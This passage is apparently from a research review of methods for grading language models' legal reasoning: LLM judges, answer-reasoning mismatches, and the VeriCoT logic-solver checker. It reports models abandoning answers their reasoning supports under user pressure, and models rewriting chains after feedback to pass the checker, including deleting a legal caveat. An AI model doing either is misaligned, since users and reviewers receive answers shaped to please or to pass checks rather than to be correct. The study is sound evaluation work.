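Nagl and colleagues then counted answers in which the result and the *Subsumtion* diverged:

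| Collection | Model answers | Wrong result, sound *Subsumtion* | Right result, weak *Subsumtion* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchathon cases | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Published exam cases | 6,959 | 16 (0.2%) | 18 (0.3%) |
| Short questions | 6,365 | 222 (3.5%) | 175 (2.7%) |

They conclude that such divergence is rare. This fairly describes the exam cases, where other faults were far more common. The same grader flagged 992 answers to the published cases as long but shallow and 541 as arguing from the wrong legal norms.

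"Rare" fits the short questions less well. The models gave 1,541 wrong decisions there, and the grader considered the *Subsumtion* (rule application) sound in 222 of them, or 14%. The published rates imply a share of about 23% for the leading closed models, 13% for the cheaper closed ones and 10% for the open-weight ones. The leading models had the highest share but made fewer wrong decisions overall.

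The output format may explain some of the difference between the collections. For short questions, the prompt specified a record with an "answer" field followed by a "reasoning" field. A model that filled them in that order answered yes or no before writing any of the visible explanation. If the explanation then supported a different answer, the model could no longer change the first field. In the exam cases, the prompt normally required the *Gutachtenstil*, which puts the result last. Nagl and colleagues didn't test the effect of the order, but it would be easy to do so by reversing the two fields.

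### What "sound *Subsumtion*" leaves open

Nagl and colleagues interpret these cases as answers decoupled from the model's own reasoning. Their counts don't establish this, because nobody read the reasoning with the final answer hidden and judged which result it supported. The grader saw the model's full response and the expert solution, and marked the result and the *Subsumtion* separately. A high mark for *Subsumtion* therefore doesn't show that it supported the correct result.

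An answer could be marked wrong and its *Subsumtion* marked sound even when the two agree. For short questions, the grader had instructions to give full or nearly full marks to defensible alternative reasoning. If a model argues carefully for a minority view and answers "no" when the expert solution is "yes", the decision counts as wrong but the *Subsumtion* may count as sound. In the exam cases, the grader had to judge later steps as if the model's earlier findings were correct, to avoid penalising the same error twice. An early mistake followed by careful application could therefore produce the same combination of marks.

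Other grading instructions could hide real mismatches. In the exam cases, contradictory results were a reason for a low *Subsumtion* mark. If a model reasoned well and then reversed its answer, the grader might record a wrong result and weak *Subsumtion*, which would look like an ordinary error. For short questions, a wrong yes-or-no decision substantially limited the total score, even where parts of the reasoning were plausible. A grader could apply that rule by deducting marks only for the result, or could also lower the *Subsumtion* mark, which would hide the mismatch.

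The 222 cases could include many that are not mismatches and leave out some real mismatches. The tables of counts don't show what mark counted as "sound" or "weak" *Subsumtion*, so it is hard to tell which effect was larger.

### How reliable the grader was

Nagl and colleagues checked the grader against human reviewers on 45 Benchathon solutions. People wrote 30 of these, 15 of them with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers from a pool of five marked each solution without knowing where it came from.

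| Measure | Human-written | Model-written |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the reviewers' average mark | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on pass or fail (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference from the reviewers' average, in points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Share of reviewers the grader could replace | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The last row comes from a test of whether a model grader can replace a human reviewer. The test compares one reviewer's marks with the other reviewers' marks on the same solutions, then compares the grader's marks with those of the same other reviewers. If the grader agrees with them about as well as the reviewer did, allowing for chance and for the lower cost of using a model, it counts as able to replace that reviewer. A grader passes if it can replace at least half of the reviewers.

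GPT-5.4-mini passed the test on human-written solutions because it could replace three of the five reviewers. It would have failed with two, and the 95% interval for its score ran from 0.15 to 0.95. On model-written solutions it could replace none of the reviewers, so it scored 0.00. Each reviewer had marked only 7 to 11 of those solutions, which makes the test very hard to pass, and the grader matched or beat two of the reviewers on more than half of the solutions they had marked. The score therefore doesn't show that its marks were worthless, but the study has no good evidence that it can replace a reviewer on model-written answers, which are the only answers in the mismatch counts. Five other grader models also failed the test on model-written solutions.

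The human marks used as the standard also varied between reviewers. The highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9 points apart on average, so even a perfect grader couldn't have agreed closely with every reviewer.

The check was also poorly suited to this purpose because all 45 solutions came from the Benchathon, where the grader found no mismatches among the 180 model answers. The short questions account for 397 of the 431 divergent cases, and they used a different marking scheme that nobody compared with human marks. The answer key shows whether a yes-or-no decision was wrong, but the grader had to judge whether the *Subsumtion* was sound.

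Even in the published exam cases, if the grader misjudged the *Subsumtion* in just 1% of the 6,959 answers, it would be wrong on about 70, more than the 34 it flagged as divergent. The results support the broad claim that mismatches are much less common than shallow analysis or wrong norms in long exam answers. They don't establish that the rate is 0.2%, and they provide less evidence about short answers.

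Someone could check this directly by removing the yes or no from the 222 short answers and asking German lawyers which decision each explanation supports. This would separate real mismatches from well-argued alternatives and vague explanations. It would be easy to run because the models' answers average about 90 words, which makes about 20,000 words of reading in total.

### Asking for the answer again

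The reader can also be the model that wrote the reasoning. *TrAC* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems. (This is a different team from the Yu and colleagues who wrote *RuleWeaver*.) The method removes the answer from the finished reasoning, adds the words "The final answer is" and lets the same model continue. A program then compares the new answer with the original.

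The two answers agreed in 87.6% of cases where the original answer was correct and 24.7% of cases where it was wrong. The test increased the running time by about 2% because the model wrote only a few extra words.

The model might have solved the problem again from the question alone, so the researchers also ran the test without the reasoning and with the reasoning shuffled. They measured how often each version ranked a correct answer above a wrong one, where guessing would score 50%. The full version scored 83.4%, compared with 73.4% for the question alone and 68.1% with shuffled reasoning. The intact reasoning therefore helped, although the model did better than chance without it.

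The 24.7% is an average, and the individual results vary widely. On one set of science and mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B was right 30.7% of the time and repeated its answer 67.4% of the time. It must have repeated at least 53% of its wrong answers, even if it repeated every correct one. A model that misreads a rule and reasons consistently from the misreading will usually give the same wrong answer twice, so this test won't detect the error.

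Many legal questions have only two possible answers, so a model choosing at random would give the same answer twice half the time. Getting the same answer on a single repeat is therefore weak evidence that the stated answer matches the reasoning. A disagreement is more informative, and a checker could use disagreements to decide which chains to read first. The researchers limit their main claims to mathematics and report mixed results elsewhere. The method also requires access to the model's full reasoning, which some companies don't provide.

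### Answers that change under pressure

Users of a legal assistant often question its answers, and Li and colleagues found that such challenges can make a model's stated answer differ from the one its reasoning reaches. They asked models general-knowledge, academic and mathematics questions, followed by eight challenges that contained no new evidence. The challenges included expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or majority opinion, and suggestions of a wrong answer. Qwen3-32B, which was also one of the tested models, then read only the reasoning in each reply and extracted the answer that the reasoning reached.

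The researchers looked at the first time each answer changed from right to wrong. On the two main sets of multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-32B's reasoning still contained the correct answer in about half of these cases when its reasoning mode was on, and in 13% to 15% when it was off.

Li and colleagues conclude that the reasoning mode creates the gap. The numbers of cases give a milder picture:

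| Question set | Reasoning mode | Answers that changed to wrong | Reasoning still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | On | 67 | about 34 |
| General knowledge | Off | 179 | about 23 |
| Academic subjects | On | 40 | 20 |
| Academic subjects | Off | 82 | about 12 |

Mismatches increased with reasoning on, but total changes fell by more than half. Much of the rise in the percentage occurred because the model made fewer errors in which both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. A user would still be better off with reasoning on, as long as someone compares the reasoning with the answer.

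Qwen3-32B might have extracted the wrong answer from its own reasoning, so the researchers had GPT-4o repeat the extraction for 100 of the mismatches. GPT-4o extracted the same answer as Qwen3-32B in 86 cases, found no clear answer in 13 and extracted a different answer in 1. Most of the mismatches were therefore definite contradictions, but in some the reasoning was vague.

The researchers also measured which answer letter Qwen3-32B assigned the highest probability immediately after its reasoning. In 84% of the mismatches, this was the correct letter, but the full reply gave a wrong one. The mismatches occurred mainly in rounds where the user had suggested a specific wrong answer. Asking for only the answer right after the reasoning, as in *TrAC*, would probably have revealed most of these cases.

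Rewriting the reply to match the reasoning did more harm than good. On general-knowledge questions, the rewrite corrected the answer in 13% of the cases where the researchers applied it and did harm in 56%. On academic questions, the figures were 19% and 35%. The reasoning often discussed both the user's wrong suggestion and the correct answer, so the rewritten reply could contain either. If a legal assistant's answer and reasoning disagree, a person should reread the application and decide which is right, because an automatic correction may produce the wrong answer.

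## Using a language model to grade the steps

Labelling chains by hand is slow, so Mishra and colleagues built a grader that uses GPT-4o to label the whole dataset. They compared its labels with the human ones on 120 chains and published counts detailed enough to calculate how often it was wrong.

### How the grader works

The grader receives the legal material, the chain and Glannon's expert answer. It checks the premises in four separate ways:

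1. One prompt looks for any error, without naming its type.
2. A second looks for misinterpretations.
3. A third looks for irrelevant premises.
4. A pair of prompts looks for invented facts. The first writes verification questions about each premise, and the second answers them from the supplied text. If an answer contradicts the premise, the grader flags it.

Another call to GPT-4o then merges the findings into one explanation for each premise. In Mistral's chain about Marla's domicile, for example, the detectors for misinterpretation and invented facts both flagged the step suggesting that a stay for the length of her course could be enough for domicile. The merged explanation kept only "misinterpretation", which is the better label because the step gets the law wrong, not the facts.

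A final call labels the conclusion. It compares the chosen option with the expert's and looks at whether any premise was flagged:

| Chosen option | Any premise flagged? | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Right | No | No error |
| Right | Yes | Right conclusion from false premises |
| Right, but the model misstates its content | – | Right conclusion with hallucinated content |
| Wrong | Yes | Wrong conclusion from false premises |
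| Wrong | No | Wrong conclusion from incomplete premises |

None of these calls checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. For the invented lease, the grader would label the premises incomplete after ruling out the other labels, even though the premises are enough to show that the notice was invalid.

The grader also records no error when every written premise is true and the chosen option is right, even if the premises are too incomplete to justify the answer. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the error is rare, since their annotators found it only once. But a test of final answers misses the same error, so adding this grader doesn't help to find it.

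### Matching explanations instead of labels

At first, Mishra and colleagues asked the grader to reproduce the annotators' exact error labels. It often labeled misinterpretations as irrelevant premises or factual hallucinations, and vice versa. The categories overlap, so two graders can find the same error but label it differently. With a single prompt, the grader also missed many invented facts, so the researchers added the verification questions.

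The grader then explained each error, and the annotators compared its explanations with their own. This is a fairer test of whether the grader found the same fault, but the result depends on how generously people match explanations, and the annotators had written the labels themselves.

### Scores on 875 chains

Mishra and colleagues ran the grader on the answers of five models to all 175 questions. The 875 chains contained 3,969 premises. Each chain received two scores:

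- Soundness = number of premises without an error ÷ total number of premises
- Correctness = 1 if every premise is free of errors and the final option is right, otherwise 0

If one of a chain's five premises is faulty, the chain gets a soundness score of 0.8 and a correctness score of 0, whatever its answer. Unlike soundness in logic, the soundness score does not depend on whether the conclusion follows from the premises, so the lease chain that ends in "valid" gets a perfect soundness score.

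The table gives each model's averages, with accuracy as the share of right options.

| Model | Soundness | Accuracy | Correctness | Fall from accuracy to correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.623 | 0.371 | 0.131 | 24.0 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.493 | 0.451 | 0.137 | 31.4 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.607 | 0.417 | 0.217 | 20.0 points |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.738 | 0.725 | 0.417 | 30.8 points |
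| GPT-4o | 0.784 | 0.737 | 0.445 | 29.2 points |

These results are for models from 2024 or earlier. The average fall was about 27 points. Mishra and colleagues take this as a sign that models often reach right answers through superficial patterns instead of genuine reasoning, but the scores can't establish that, because a chain loses its correctness point for any flagged premise, including a true but irrelevant one that had no effect on the answer. The grader may also have flagged a sound premise.

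GPT-4o's own scores need particular caution because GPT-4o was also the grader, and nobody checked its grading of its own reasoning. The 120 hand-labelled chains came only from the other four models.

### How often the grader was wrong

Adding up the published counts for the four models gives these totals:

| Human label | Grader agreed there was an error | Grader agreed there was no error | Disagreed | Total |
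|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty premise | 115 | – | 17 | 132 |
| Clean premise | – | 361 | 44 | 405 |

The grader caught 87% of the faulty premises and wrongly flagged 11% of the clean ones. One passage in the paper's appendix swaps the ranges for these two rates, but the table of counts is clear. Some of the 17 misses may be premises the grader flagged for the wrong reason, since agreement required a matching explanation.

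Because clean premises were three times as common as faulty ones, 44 of the grader's 159 flags were false alarms, and only 72% were right. The share of correct flags would be lower if the model being graded made fewer mistakes. If 5% of its premises were faulty and the grader's error rates stayed the same, about 30% of the flags would be right.

False alarms affect the correctness score most, because a single one reduces a chain's score to 0. If false alarms were independent, the probability of a clean chain of five premises having none would be 0.89 to the fifth power, or about 56%, so the grader would flag about 44% of such chains.

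The real rate seems to have been lower. In a separate table comparing the labels for conclusions, the grader gave an error label to 8 of the 36 conclusions (22%) that people considered error-free. False alarms may have clustered in a few chains or occurred in chains that also had real errors.

One of the paper's examples looks like a false alarm. A model wrote that Marla's intent was "somewhat ambiguous", then correctly concluded that she was domiciled in Colorado because she had no definite plan to leave. The grader flagged the remark about ambiguity as a misinterpretation, so the chain got a correctness score of 0. But Mishra and colleagues also describe her plans as ambiguous elsewhere.

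Correctness is much closer to accuracy with human labels. On the 30 hand-labelled questions, correctness was about 12 points below accuracy on average across the four models, compared with about 27 points when the grader scored the same models on the full set. The 8 rejected conclusions could account for at most 7 points of that difference. The models may have reasoned worse on the other questions, or the grader may have been stricter on chains that were not used to develop it.

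Llama-3-8B's results suggest that the grader's strictness was at least part of the cause. The model's soundness score was 0.718 from human labels on the 30 questions but 0.493 from the grader on all 175, even though its accuracy was slightly higher on the full set. On the hand-labelled chains, the grader found errors in about as many of Llama's premises as people did. Checking this would require a new sample of hand-labelled chains, because Mishra and colleagues used the same 120 to develop the error categories and to test the grader.

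### Changing the grader's model

Mishra and colleagues also tested Gemini 1.5 Flash in place of GPT-4o on Mistral's chains, using the same prompts. Gemini detected 78.1% of the faulty premises but labelled only 20.61% of the clean ones correctly. GPT-4o's figures on the same chains were 85.3% and 86.17%.

The paper describes Gemini as comparable to GPT-4o at identifying errors, but less effective overall. This overstates Gemini's performance, because it flagged about 79% of clean premises and 78% of faulty ones, so its flags didn't help identify which premises were wrong. Published grading prompts therefore aren't a validated grader until someone has tested them with the model that will run them.

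### Putting the error definitions in the prompt

If a grader can use the error definitions to find faults, the model answering the question might use them to avoid faults. Mishra and colleagues tested this with Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3-8B, using four ways of prompting for step-by-step reasoning:

| Prompting method | Gemini, without → with definitions | Llama, without → with definitions |
|---|---|---|
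| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 63.31% → 64.50% | 53.71% → 57.14% |
| Plan first, then solve | 59.17% → 62.13% | 50.29% → 52.00% |
| Answer, then self-correct | 61.54% → 59.76% | 48.58% → 52.57% |
| Choose a reasoning structure first | 64.50% → 63.31% | 47.42% → 49.14% |

The largest gain was 4 points, or seven questions out of 175, and Gemini's accuracy fell with two of the methods. Differences this small could easily be noise. GPT-4o's accuracy with ordinary step-by-step prompting is 73.7% in one of the paper's tables and 82.56% in another, a gap more than twice the largest gain. The experiment measured only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the definitions improved the reasoning.

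### Comparing a chain with expert reasoning

Another approach is to measure how much of an expert's analysis the model reproduces. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) does this with MSLR, a dataset of 1,389 Chinese insider trading decisions. Legal experts, with help from language models, broke each decision into about 43 items, such as when the inside information arose and which law applied.

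The first of their two measures, IRAC Recall, is the share of these items that the model's reasoning matches. Dates and amounts must match exactly, while descriptions need only be similar enough in meaning. The second is a grade from a language model for the quality of the reasoning, with A worth 1 point, B worth half a point and C worth nothing. Both scores are out of 100 in this table:

| Model | IRAC Recall | Grade for reasoning |
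|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.81 | 94.82 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.74 | 93.70 |
| GPT-4o | 66.06 | 68.47 |
| o1-mini | 72.49 | 69.69 |

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o reproduced almost the same share of the expert analysis, but their grades were 26 points apart. Yu, Lin and colleagues conclude that reasoning can look coherent without following the path legal decision-makers take. That is plausible, but a low recall score can also have harmless causes, because the items to match include the trader's gender and year of birth, which a good analyst has little reason to mention.

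Neither measure separately checks whether the conclusion follows from the reasoning. A chain could match every expert item except the result and still have a high recall score. Under the grading prompt, an answer earns an A if it covers six stages, from the formation of the inside information to the penalty, with rigorous logic, correct law and a reasonable conclusion, so a single grade combines all of these criteria. In the printed case study, the grader gave an A to an answer that omitted one of the six stages, the calculation of illegal gains.

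Legal experts assessed 380 of the outputs and agreed with the automatic grade 87.96% of the time. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement. The grader is DeepSeek-R1 in the main text but DeepSeek-V3 in the appendix, so it is unclear which model did the grading. If it was R1, the model that received the highest grade in the study was grading its own outputs.

### Checking each step as the model writes it

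The graders described so far mark a finished chain and require an expert answer. In *LegalReasoner*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that checks each step as the system reasons about a Hong Kong case, without access to the court's decision. If the verifier rejects a step, the system classifies the fault as one of eight types and tries to repair the step. One type covers conclusions that lack factual support or contradict the facts.

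The verifier learned from scores that used the court's real decision. Each training step had three scores between 0 and 1:

- Correctness is GPT-4's judgement of whether the step fits the facts and legal logic.
- Progressiveness is its judgement of whether the step moves the reasoning towards a decision.
- Potential is the share of sampled continuations from that step that reach the court's decision.

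A step's overall score is the lowest of its three scores, and the system flags anything below 0.5, so a step with scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.33 is flagged. Taking the lowest score prevents a step's apparent usefulness from offsetting a legal error. But the potential score can penalise a correct step if the model tends to go wrong afterwards.

On 160 hand-labelled steps, the verifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 83.5% for GPT-4 without special training, a difference of three or four steps. The sample came from the dataset's training portion, so the verifier may have seen some of these steps before. Accuracy also doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms, which have very different effects on a long chain of steps.

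With verification and correction, the system agreed with the court on whether to support the claim in 80.27% of cases, up from 74.49% without them. When an ordinary prompted model replaced the trained verifier, agreement was still 78.12%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the special training. But these figures measure only the final decisions, and a system can reach the court's decision for reasons that don't support it.

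### Tests of newer graders

The models used as graders in 2026 are much stronger, but the evidence on how well they judge legal reasoning is mixed. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro as graders of GPT-5.4's analyses of free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. With the court's own reasoning for comparison, the models and three senior law students judged whether each of four required steps was present and how thorough it was.

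The graders matched the students on presence 96% to 98% of the time. On thoroughness, their scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). The graders also agreed with one another more than the students did (0.41 compared with 0.09, where 0 is chance agreement), and the study concludes from this that the graders share a scoring pattern of their own.

The students' low agreement makes that conclusion less secure. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the average of three would have a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect grader's scores would correlate with that average at only about 0.5. Most scores were 4 or 5 out of 5, so there was little variation to agree on. The result is weak evidence about how good these graders are, though it is a good reason not to rely on them for thoroughness.

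Human graders agreed with one another far more when the questions were more specific. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) broke Korean judgments into individual issues. For each issue, the grader decided whether the model had raised it and reached the court's conclusion on it. Agreement on the resulting scores was 0.87 between two groups of lawyers, and 0.62 to 0.74 between the lawyers and the stronger model graders. Half of the score depends on the final court order, which is easier to check than the reasoning. The model graders also agreed with one another more on these scores than when they gave each answer a single overall mark.

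The grader that Lee and colleagues examined most closely was too lenient, unlike the one built by Mishra and colleagues. It often gave credit for a legal concept that only resembled the right one. Graders can therefore be too lenient or too strict, so we can't assume their scores are a minimum or a maximum.

Graders' agreement with legal experts also varied in other tests. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a grader's scores on 50 appeal cases correlated with those of four legal experts at 0.71 for logical reasoning but only 0.45 for factual consistency. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) tested something closer to the blind spot described above, whether the reasons extracted from a case were sufficient for its outcome. Most graders reached only fair agreement with one expert, and the sample of 30 documents was too small for a reliable estimate.

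### Working with and without an expert answer

An expert answer makes grading easier, but it can also mislead the grader. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exams in general, found that small graders gave much the same scores as expensive ones if they had a marking scheme, and that nearly all of the scheme's benefit came from the official answer. On Korean statute questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found 88.3% agreement between its grader and people. But when the reference answer was short, the grader tended to penalise correct details missing from that answer.

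The 87% detection rate for GPT-4o doesn't apply to reviewing a real contract, because the reviewer has no expert answer to supply. *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a grader that doesn't need one and scores the order, completeness, correctness and repetition of the steps. But its "correctness" score checks whether each step plays a suitable role in the reasoning, and a step can do that without following from the earlier ones.

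*GRACE* (2026), which covers Canadian law, offers a more useful procedure. Its grader must work out its own result from the statute before reading the answer's conclusion, and must name a specific defect whenever it gives less than full marks. These rules should make it harder for a confident answer to sway the grader, and a person can check each named defect against the text.

### What to report

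Anyone who publishes scores from a model grader should name the exact model and version, print the prompts, and say whether the grader was given an expert answer. The Gemini result shows how much the scores can depend on the model and version. It also matters whether the prompt covers several criteria, because *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that the verdict on one criterion can change with the others in the prompt.

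Missed errors and false alarms need separate rates, with the counts behind them, from chains that nobody used to develop the grader. With both rates, a reader can correct the total:

True share of faulty steps = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

GPT-4o's soundness score of 0.784 means that the grader flagged about 21.6% of the model's premises. Correcting for the grader's false-alarm rate of 10.9% and detection rate of 87.1% would lower that share to about 14% and raise the soundness score to about 0.86. This assumes that the grader was as accurate on GPT-4o's chains as on the others.

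Reports should also state how well people agreed with each other on the same steps. In *SoK*, a review of methods for grading written legal answers, Nagl (2026) found that studies rarely report this. Nagl also found no test of how graders treat defensible alternative solutions or follow-on errors, which are steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. A soundness score can count one misunderstanding several times if later premises repeat it, so reports should say how the grader handles such repetition.

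Finally, a grader needs control answers whose quality is already known. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives its three graders the reference solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. To test for unsupported conclusions, one could add a correct chain with its conclusion reversed and another that keeps the right conclusion but lacks a premise it needs. In the lease example, the second control would leave out the delivery date and still answer "invalid". A grader that accepts this answer isn't checking whether the conclusion follows.

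## Checking each step with a logic solver

A logic solver can test directly whether a conclusion follows once the chain of reasoning is translated into formulas. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) built VeriCoT, which does this one step at a time. It uses a language model to write the formulas and the solver Z3 to test them.

### What happens to each step

VeriCoT keeps a list of accepted statements, which is empty at the start. It takes each step of the chain through up to five stages:

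1. The model translates the step into a formula. If the vocabulary so far has no term for something in the step, the model adds one and tries again, up to three times.
2. Z3 tests whether the formula contradicts the accepted statements.
3. If it doesn't, Z3 tests whether the accepted statements already entail it. If they do, the step passes.
4. If they don't, the model looks for supporting premises in the supplied text or in common sense. It discards any that contradict the accepted statements and adds the rest, and Z3 repeats the entailment test.
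5. As an option, a model judge reads the added premises. It decides whether the text supports those attributed to the text, and whether the common-sense ones are acceptable.

A step that fails gets one of three labels:

- **Untranslatable** means that the model could not express the step in the logic VeriCoT uses, or kept writing formulas with syntax errors.
- **Contradiction** means that the accepted statements rule the step out.
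- **Ungrounded** means that the step could be true, but VeriCoT found no premises that would entail it.

A chain fails if any step fails. The last two labels separate two faults that Mishra and colleagues merged. A contradicted conclusion is a bad inference, while an ungrounded one lacks a premise.

Inconsistent and ungrounded claims are easy to confuse, and Feng and colleagues confuse them in their own worked example. Charlie was born in 2005, and a common-sense premise is that he was at most 18 in 2023. They write that VeriCoT would report the claim "Charlie is at most 15" as inconsistent with this premise. But someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18, so both can be true. The right label is "ungrounded", because the premise doesn't establish that Charlie is at most 15.

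The published algorithm adds a step to its list of accepted statements even if the step is ungrounded. Later steps that depend on it can then pass, so a reader should start with the first failed step and distrust any that depend on it.

### The lease in formulas

The invented lease shows how the labels work. The formulas here were translated by hand, and a model might choose different ones. Day 1 is 1 June, so 25 June is day 25 and 31 May is day 0. ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if".

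| Step | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The lease requires written notice, delivered at least 30 days before the tenant leaves. | Valid ↔ (Written ∧ Leave − Delivered ≥ 30) | Passes, with the lease clause as its premise |
| 2. The landlord received the tenant's letter on 1 June. | Delivered = 1 | Passes, with the file as its source |
| 3. The tenant left on 25 June. | Leave = 25 | Passes, with the file as its source |
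| 4. The notice was therefore valid. | Valid | Contradiction |

Leave − Delivered is 24, so the right-hand side of the first formula is false, and Valid must be false too. VeriCoT stops at the second stage and does not search for a premise that might support step 4.

If step 2 is removed from the chain and the delivery date is removed from the file, Z3 can make Valid true by setting Delivered to −30 (1 May) and false by setting it to 1 (1 June). The accepted statements therefore neither contradict nor entail the conclusion. The model searches the file for a delivery date and finds none, so VeriCoT labels the step "ungrounded".

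If the file did give 1 May as the delivery date, "valid" would be the right answer, but step 4 would still need another premise, because the formula requires Written and the chain mentions only a letter. VeriCoT would have to add the assumption that a letter counts as writing. It would list that assumption with the other premises, where a reader can accept or reject it.

### Results on tax questions

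Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on SARA, the StAtutory Reasoning Assessment, which pairs nine lightly edited sections of the US federal tax code with invented cases. Most questions ask whether a provision applies to someone, and the rest ask how much tax they owe. The researchers used 367 questions from *LegalBench*'s version of SARA and ran every method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

The VeriCoT paper compares its method with three alternatives. The first is VeriCoT without the search for premises. The second is Explanation-Refiner, an earlier system that translates an explanation into logic and repairs it with a theorem prover. The third splits the chain of reasoning into steps and writes all the formulas at once. If a step is taken from the text or common sense, this method tests it only for consistency.

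| Method | Chains that passed | Passed chains with the right answer | All chains with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriCoT | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |
| VeriCoT without added premises | 0.6% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Explanation-Refiner | 6.8% | 92.0% | 80.0% |
| Direct translation | 4.8% | 94.1% | 77.7% |

VeriCoT passed more than twice as many chains as any alternative, although the chains that Explanation-Refiner and direct translation passed had the right answer slightly more often. Nearly all of VeriCoT's passes depended on its search for premises. Without that search, it passed only about two chains, one of which had the right answer.

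From the table's figures, about 79% of the chains VeriCoT rejected had the right answer. Chains that passed and had the right answer made up 13.2% of the total (15.2% × 87.0%). Since 80.0% of all chains had the right answer, 66.8% had the right answer but failed. VeriCoT rejected 84.8% of chains in total, which gives 66.8 ÷ 84.8, or about 79%.

Rejected chains were therefore right almost as often as chains in general. The risk of a wrong answer is 20% before running VeriCoT, about 21% after a rejection, and 13% after a pass. Even the lower risk after a pass is uncertain, because the percentages imply only about 54 passes. In a sample that small, the difference in accuracy between passed chains (87%) and rejected chains (79%) could be chance.

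This calculation concerns wrong answers, not unsupported ones. Some rejected chains with right answers may have had bad reasoning, which the system is supposed to find. Nobody read the rejected chains to count how many conclusions lacked support, so the study doesn't give a false-alarm rate.

### Why sound chains fail

The pass rate is low partly because a chain passes only if every step does. If each step in a five-step chain has an independent 69% chance of passing, the whole chain will pass about 15% of the time.

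"Ungrounded" was the most common failure label. Feng and colleagues interpret this as evidence that models make too many unsupported assumptions. But VeriCoT may also have missed premises that were there, and it can apply the label to a remark that the conclusion doesn't need. In one of their examples, a logic puzzle about animals, the chain of reasoning includes the claim that no animal eats another except where the puzzle mentions it. Nothing in the puzzle establishes this, so the step is ungrounded, but the answer is correct and the argument doesn't depend on that step.

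In one example from SARA, a reasoning chain failed VeriCoT's check because it included a caveat. Alice, an American employer, paid Bob $3,200 for agricultural labor, and the question is whether section 3306(c)(1) applies. Under the supplied text, the section applies to agricultural labor, so the answer is yes. The chain reached that answer but included a caveat that there might be jurisdictional issues the text didn't address. VeriCoT could not turn "might be" into a formula, so it labelled the step "untranslatable".

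### What feedback changed

When a chain failed, the researchers gave the model the formulas, the added premises and the errors, and asked it to revise its reasoning. VeriCoT's pass rate on SARA rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, and accuracy rose from 80.0% to 81.4%, or about five more correct answers. When the model also received the judge's comments on the premises, the results were slightly worse than without them, with a pass rate of 23.0% and accuracy of 81.0%.

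The share of chains that both passed and had the right answer rose by 8.4 points, six times the gain in accuracy. Most of these new passes were probably on questions that the model had already answered correctly. Chains that still failed had the right answer about 80% of the time, so a rejection was as uninformative about the answer as before.

The same pattern is clearer in the version without added premises. Its pass rate rose from 0.6% to 16.1% after feedback, while its accuracy changed by 0.3 points. The model had mainly rewritten its chains in a form the checker would accept. On SARA, the share of chains that passed with the right answer rose by 13.3 points for this version and 11.7 points for Explanation-Refiner. Both gains were larger than VeriCoT's, although Feng and colleagues describe VeriCoT as having the strongest improvements on every dataset.

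The revised chain about Alice and Bob passed because the model deleted the sentence about jurisdiction. That sentence didn't affect the answer to this question, but in real legal work a caveat about what the text leaves out can be the most useful part of an answer. A system that rewards passing the check encourages the removal of such caveats.

### What a pass proves

Passing the solver's check proves that the formulas for the steps follow from the formulas for the premises. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee the chain itself is sound, because the model may have mistranslated a step or added a false premise.

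The study used a model judge to estimate how good the premises were. On SARA, the judge approved 93.5% of premises attributed to the text but only 83.9% of common-sense ones, the lowest common-sense rate among the three datasets. If a chain needed three common-sense premises and each had an independent 84% chance of being acceptable, all three would be acceptable only 59% of the time. The study reports no human check of these judgements. The judge was optional, and the 15.2% pass rate doesn't appear to depend on its approval.

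Formulas can also be consistent only in an unrealistic case. Another example in the paper is a question about whether certain channels in cell membranes could deliver drugs. VeriCoT rejected the first chain because its premises let large molecules through the channels but also said that only small ones could pass. The revised chain passed, according to the paper. But its formulas still include both the size limit and a premise that large molecules can enter, so they can all be true only if no large molecules exist. Z3 finds them consistent because no formula requires large molecules to exist.

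### A convenient premise

The search for common-sense premises is the riskiest stage for legal work because a model can introduce a rule of law there without a source. Both chains about Alice and Bob relied on the premise that section 3306(c)(1) covers anyone who performs agricultural labor. VeriCoT recorded this as common sense, which did no harm here because the supplied text had nearly the same wording. But the full statute treats farm work for larger employers differently, and a reader couldn't learn that from common sense.

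In the lease, a small mistranslation followed by a convenient premise would be enough to rescue the wrong answer. Suppose the model overlooks the word "only" and translates the clause as a one-way rule, where → means "if … then":

(Written ∧ Leave − Delivered ≥ 30) → Valid

With 24 days' notice, Valid is now possible instead of contradicted, so VeriCoT moves on to look for support. The model could offer the "common-sense" premise that a landlord who gets a letter before the tenant leaves has received proper notice:

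(Written ∧ Delivered < Leave) → Valid

The new premise is consistent with everything on the list, and it entails the conclusion once VeriCoT has added that a letter is written. Z3 works correctly, but the chain still passes with the wrong answer, and only the model judge could still reject it.

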